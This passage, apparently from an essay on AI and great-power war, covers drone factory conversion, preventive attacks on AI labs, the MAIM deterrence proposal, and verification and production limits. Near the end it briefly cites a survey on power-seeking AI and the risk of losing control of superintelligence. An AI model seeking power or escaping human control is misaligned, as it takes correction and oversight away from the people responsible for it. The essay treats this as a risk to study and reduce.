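Losing a machine can also give a government less reason to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump called off a planned retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If other leaders reasoned the same way, automation might lead to more small attacks but fewer that grew into wars. One case is too little evidence to tell which effect would be larger.

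The political difficulty of going to war also depends on whose consent a government needs. A state that fights with robots instead of conscripts does not have to persuade or coerce conscripts and their families.

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that people might have even fewer qualms about outgrowing a rival than about disarming it. A state could claim unowned resources at sea and in space without attacking anyone, but its rival might see force as the only way to avoid a permanent disadvantage. Powell described this kind of dispute, in which whoever gains the resources also becomes stronger in every later dispute.

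### Factories that could turn to arms

Convertible capacity, the civilian industry that could make weapons, might let rivals keep small arsenals in peacetime. But the smaller the arsenals, the more a state gains by secretly starting to arm first. Suppose two states could each make 250,000 drones a week by converting their factories, and state A converts a week before state B notices. The table shows A's chance of winning, assuming that chance equals A's share of the two states' drones.

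| Drones each state starts with | Drones after the secret week | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 350,000 against 100,000 | 78% |
| 1 million | 1.25 million against 1 million | 56% |
| 5 million | 5.25 million against 5 million | 51% |

Two states that disarmed but kept their factories might therefore trust each other less in a crisis than two that kept large forces. This gives them a reason to store weapons even if they would prefer to rely on their factories. They have less reason to store small drones that soon become obsolete.

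Mobilisation had a similar effect in 1914, when Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before the Russian army was ready, so German leaders thought they could not wait, and they declared war on Russia on 1 August. A government that saw its rival converting factories might attack before the new weapons were ready. Such an attack would be pre-emptive rather than preventive, because the government would expect to be attacked soon rather than fear being weaker in later years.

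Factories converted to military production would be harder to recognise than trains full of soldiers. Brundage doubts that outside observers could tell from visible signs alone whether computing power was being used for civilian or military purposes. Automated factories could pose the same problem, since new software might switch a production line from delivery drones to attack drones overnight.

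Monitoring explosives production might give better warning. Explosives factories are widely spaced and easier to identify, and civilian industry needs far less explosive than a large war would. If two states watched each other's explosives plants and stores, neither could gain much of a secret lead by converting its drone factories. Such monitoring would not work for weapons that need no explosives, such as drones that jam communications.

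### Whether a state would attack to stop its rival

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND study of three scenarios, concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It finds that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. According to the newsletter Import AI, the study also found that war is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage.

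The bargaining example suggests why a monopolist would be more likely to attack than a lagging state. A monopolist with a 90% chance of winning now, and a 50% chance once its rival caught up, could expect 800 from fighting and at most 650 from peace. A lagging state whose chance was falling from 30% to 10% could expect 200 from fighting and up to 290 from peace. The lagging state may be more afraid, but it is less able to improve its position by force.

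An attacker could target laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies or researchers, according to Karl Mueller's chapter in the RAND collection. Possible methods include missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, and a government could deny responsibility for some of these. Threats of retaliation may not deter an attack if the victim can't prove who carried it out.

Stopping an industrial explosion by force would be much harder than damaging a few laboratories. If a rival's output doubles every year, destroying half its industry sets it back by only a year, and canceling a two-year lead would require destroying three quarters of its industry. By McNamara's figures, destroying that much of Soviet industry would have taken more than 200 one-megaton warheads, so such an attack could resemble an all-out nuclear war.

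An attacker could do more with less force if the rival depended on a few chip factories or had not yet used its AI to build a large stock of robots. A state that meant to act would therefore do best to act early, like the followers in Sytsma's simulations.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung weigh the case for and against expecting such a war. They write that a race would carry three risks: a rival might overtake the state that started it, the race might cause a war, and people might lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

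Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a rival's programme, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war over research that looked harmless. But they think that if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, a government might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

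The first of these doubts may not last. Trump has already declared that whoever wins AI wins, although saying so is very different from being willing to fight over it. Nuclear weapons are a more lasting reason for restraint, because they make an attack dangerous whatever leaders believe about AI.

States would also struggle to tell who was ahead. AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already disabled some of its systems. This uncertainty could discourage a state from attacking if it wasn't sure it was falling behind. But it could also lead both sides to expect victory, and then no settlement would satisfy both.

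Past behaviour gives some reason to hope that a fast shift in power would not lead to war. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025), but it did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. China might also see little reason to attack American AI laboratories. Mueller suggests that its leaders could let the United States go first, copy the results and then put them to better use.

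Taiwan is a more likely starting point for a war. It makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. The two powers might already fight over Taiwan, and a race for AI would make it more valuable to both. A crisis there could therefore turn into a war that neither side would have started over data centres alone.

### Proposals for restraint

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would disrupt the project with covert operations and, if necessary, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and think it already describes the relationship between the leading powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make the stages of escalation clear, build data centres far from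 cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside the data centres.

RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to attack, because no clear threshold separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance. He adds that nuclear deterrence has kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to be ready to strike first.

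These are good objections, and industrial growth adds another. Sabotaging an AI model might delay the next generation of robots, but existing robots would keep building. MAIM could therefore slow a race early on but would do little about a large industrial gap once it had opened.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would make a sudden loss of security less likely. The United States and China could promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other's progress closely, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and make their data centres and infrastructure harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it.

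Resilience reduces what an attacker can gain, and it threatens a rival less than new missiles would. But it does not stop power from shifting. Even if AI improves gradually, an economy that doubles every year can leave a rival far behind within a few years. Promises not to attack would be hard to believe if one side had become much stronger.

Limits on production would slow the shift. If states agreed to double their output no faster than every four years, a two-year lead would give the leading state 1.4 times the later state's production instead of four times. The later state's chance of winning would fall from 50% to 41% instead of to 20%, and it could get up to about 570 from peace instead of 380. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that states might reasonably prefer doubling every year to doubling every month, but that each would fear that the others were growing at full speed.

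An agreement would therefore need inspection. Brundage suggests that states could track advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and require their owners to account for most of the computing done on them. Factories are more varied and widespread than chips, so counting every robot would be harder. Total energy use might be easier to check, because large power stations and solar farms are visible from space. A cap on energy use would limit how much the factories could make, though checking it would not reveal what they were making.

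In the same RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose making military AI distinguishable from civilian AI instead of limiting AI itself. A group of leading states and companies would set common standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable digital marks. For automated factories, a similar rule might require weapons to use parts not found in civilian products. Converting factories to weapons production would then be slower and easier to notice, but states would lose some of the savings from using civilian parts.

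The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has proposed a verified international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040. On Reserve's podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, two of its researchers say the economy could still double within a year under this plan. The plan would therefore need separate limits on industry to prevent a fast shift in material power. Its safeguard against a breakdown is "mutually assured compute destruction", which would give every party an incentive to destroy its own computing power if the agreement failed. This would reduce the reward for cheating, but governments would have to give up valuable equipment just when they trusted each other least.

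Pimpale raises a difficulty that applies to all such limits. A state that is clearly ahead has no incentive to join a treaty that benefits only the state behind. States might therefore find it easier to agree before they know who will lead. This uncertainty could help them negotiate in calmer times, even though it makes a crisis dangerous.

Even the leader in an AI race has something to gain from slowing down, because it risks losing control of its AI. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race that China does not yet seem determined to pursue.

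A leader could also share its growth by sending a rival goods or money. The AI Futures Project imagines a citizen dividend of $1 million a year, rising to $10 million by 2040. If people in other countries received such payments, they would have a great deal to lose from war. But the leader could stop the transfers whenever it liked, so they would not solve the commitment problem.

Sharing robots and factories would be more convincing, because the recipient could keep using them if relations broke down. The leader would not have to give up its advantage. In the example of a state whose chance of winning starts at 60%, peace is possible as long as that chance stays at or above one third, which in the contest model means having at least half as many arms as the leader. But the leader's voters might object to equipping a rival, and the rival might use the machines to catch up and become the threat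 itself. The United States currently does the opposite of sharing by restricting exports of AI chips.

AGI might eventually let states make binding commitments, a possibility that Rendall and colleagues mention. For instance, two states might program the software that runs their factories to make no more than an agreed number of weapons, and inspect it jointly. Each would still have to be confident that the other had no hidden factories running different software.
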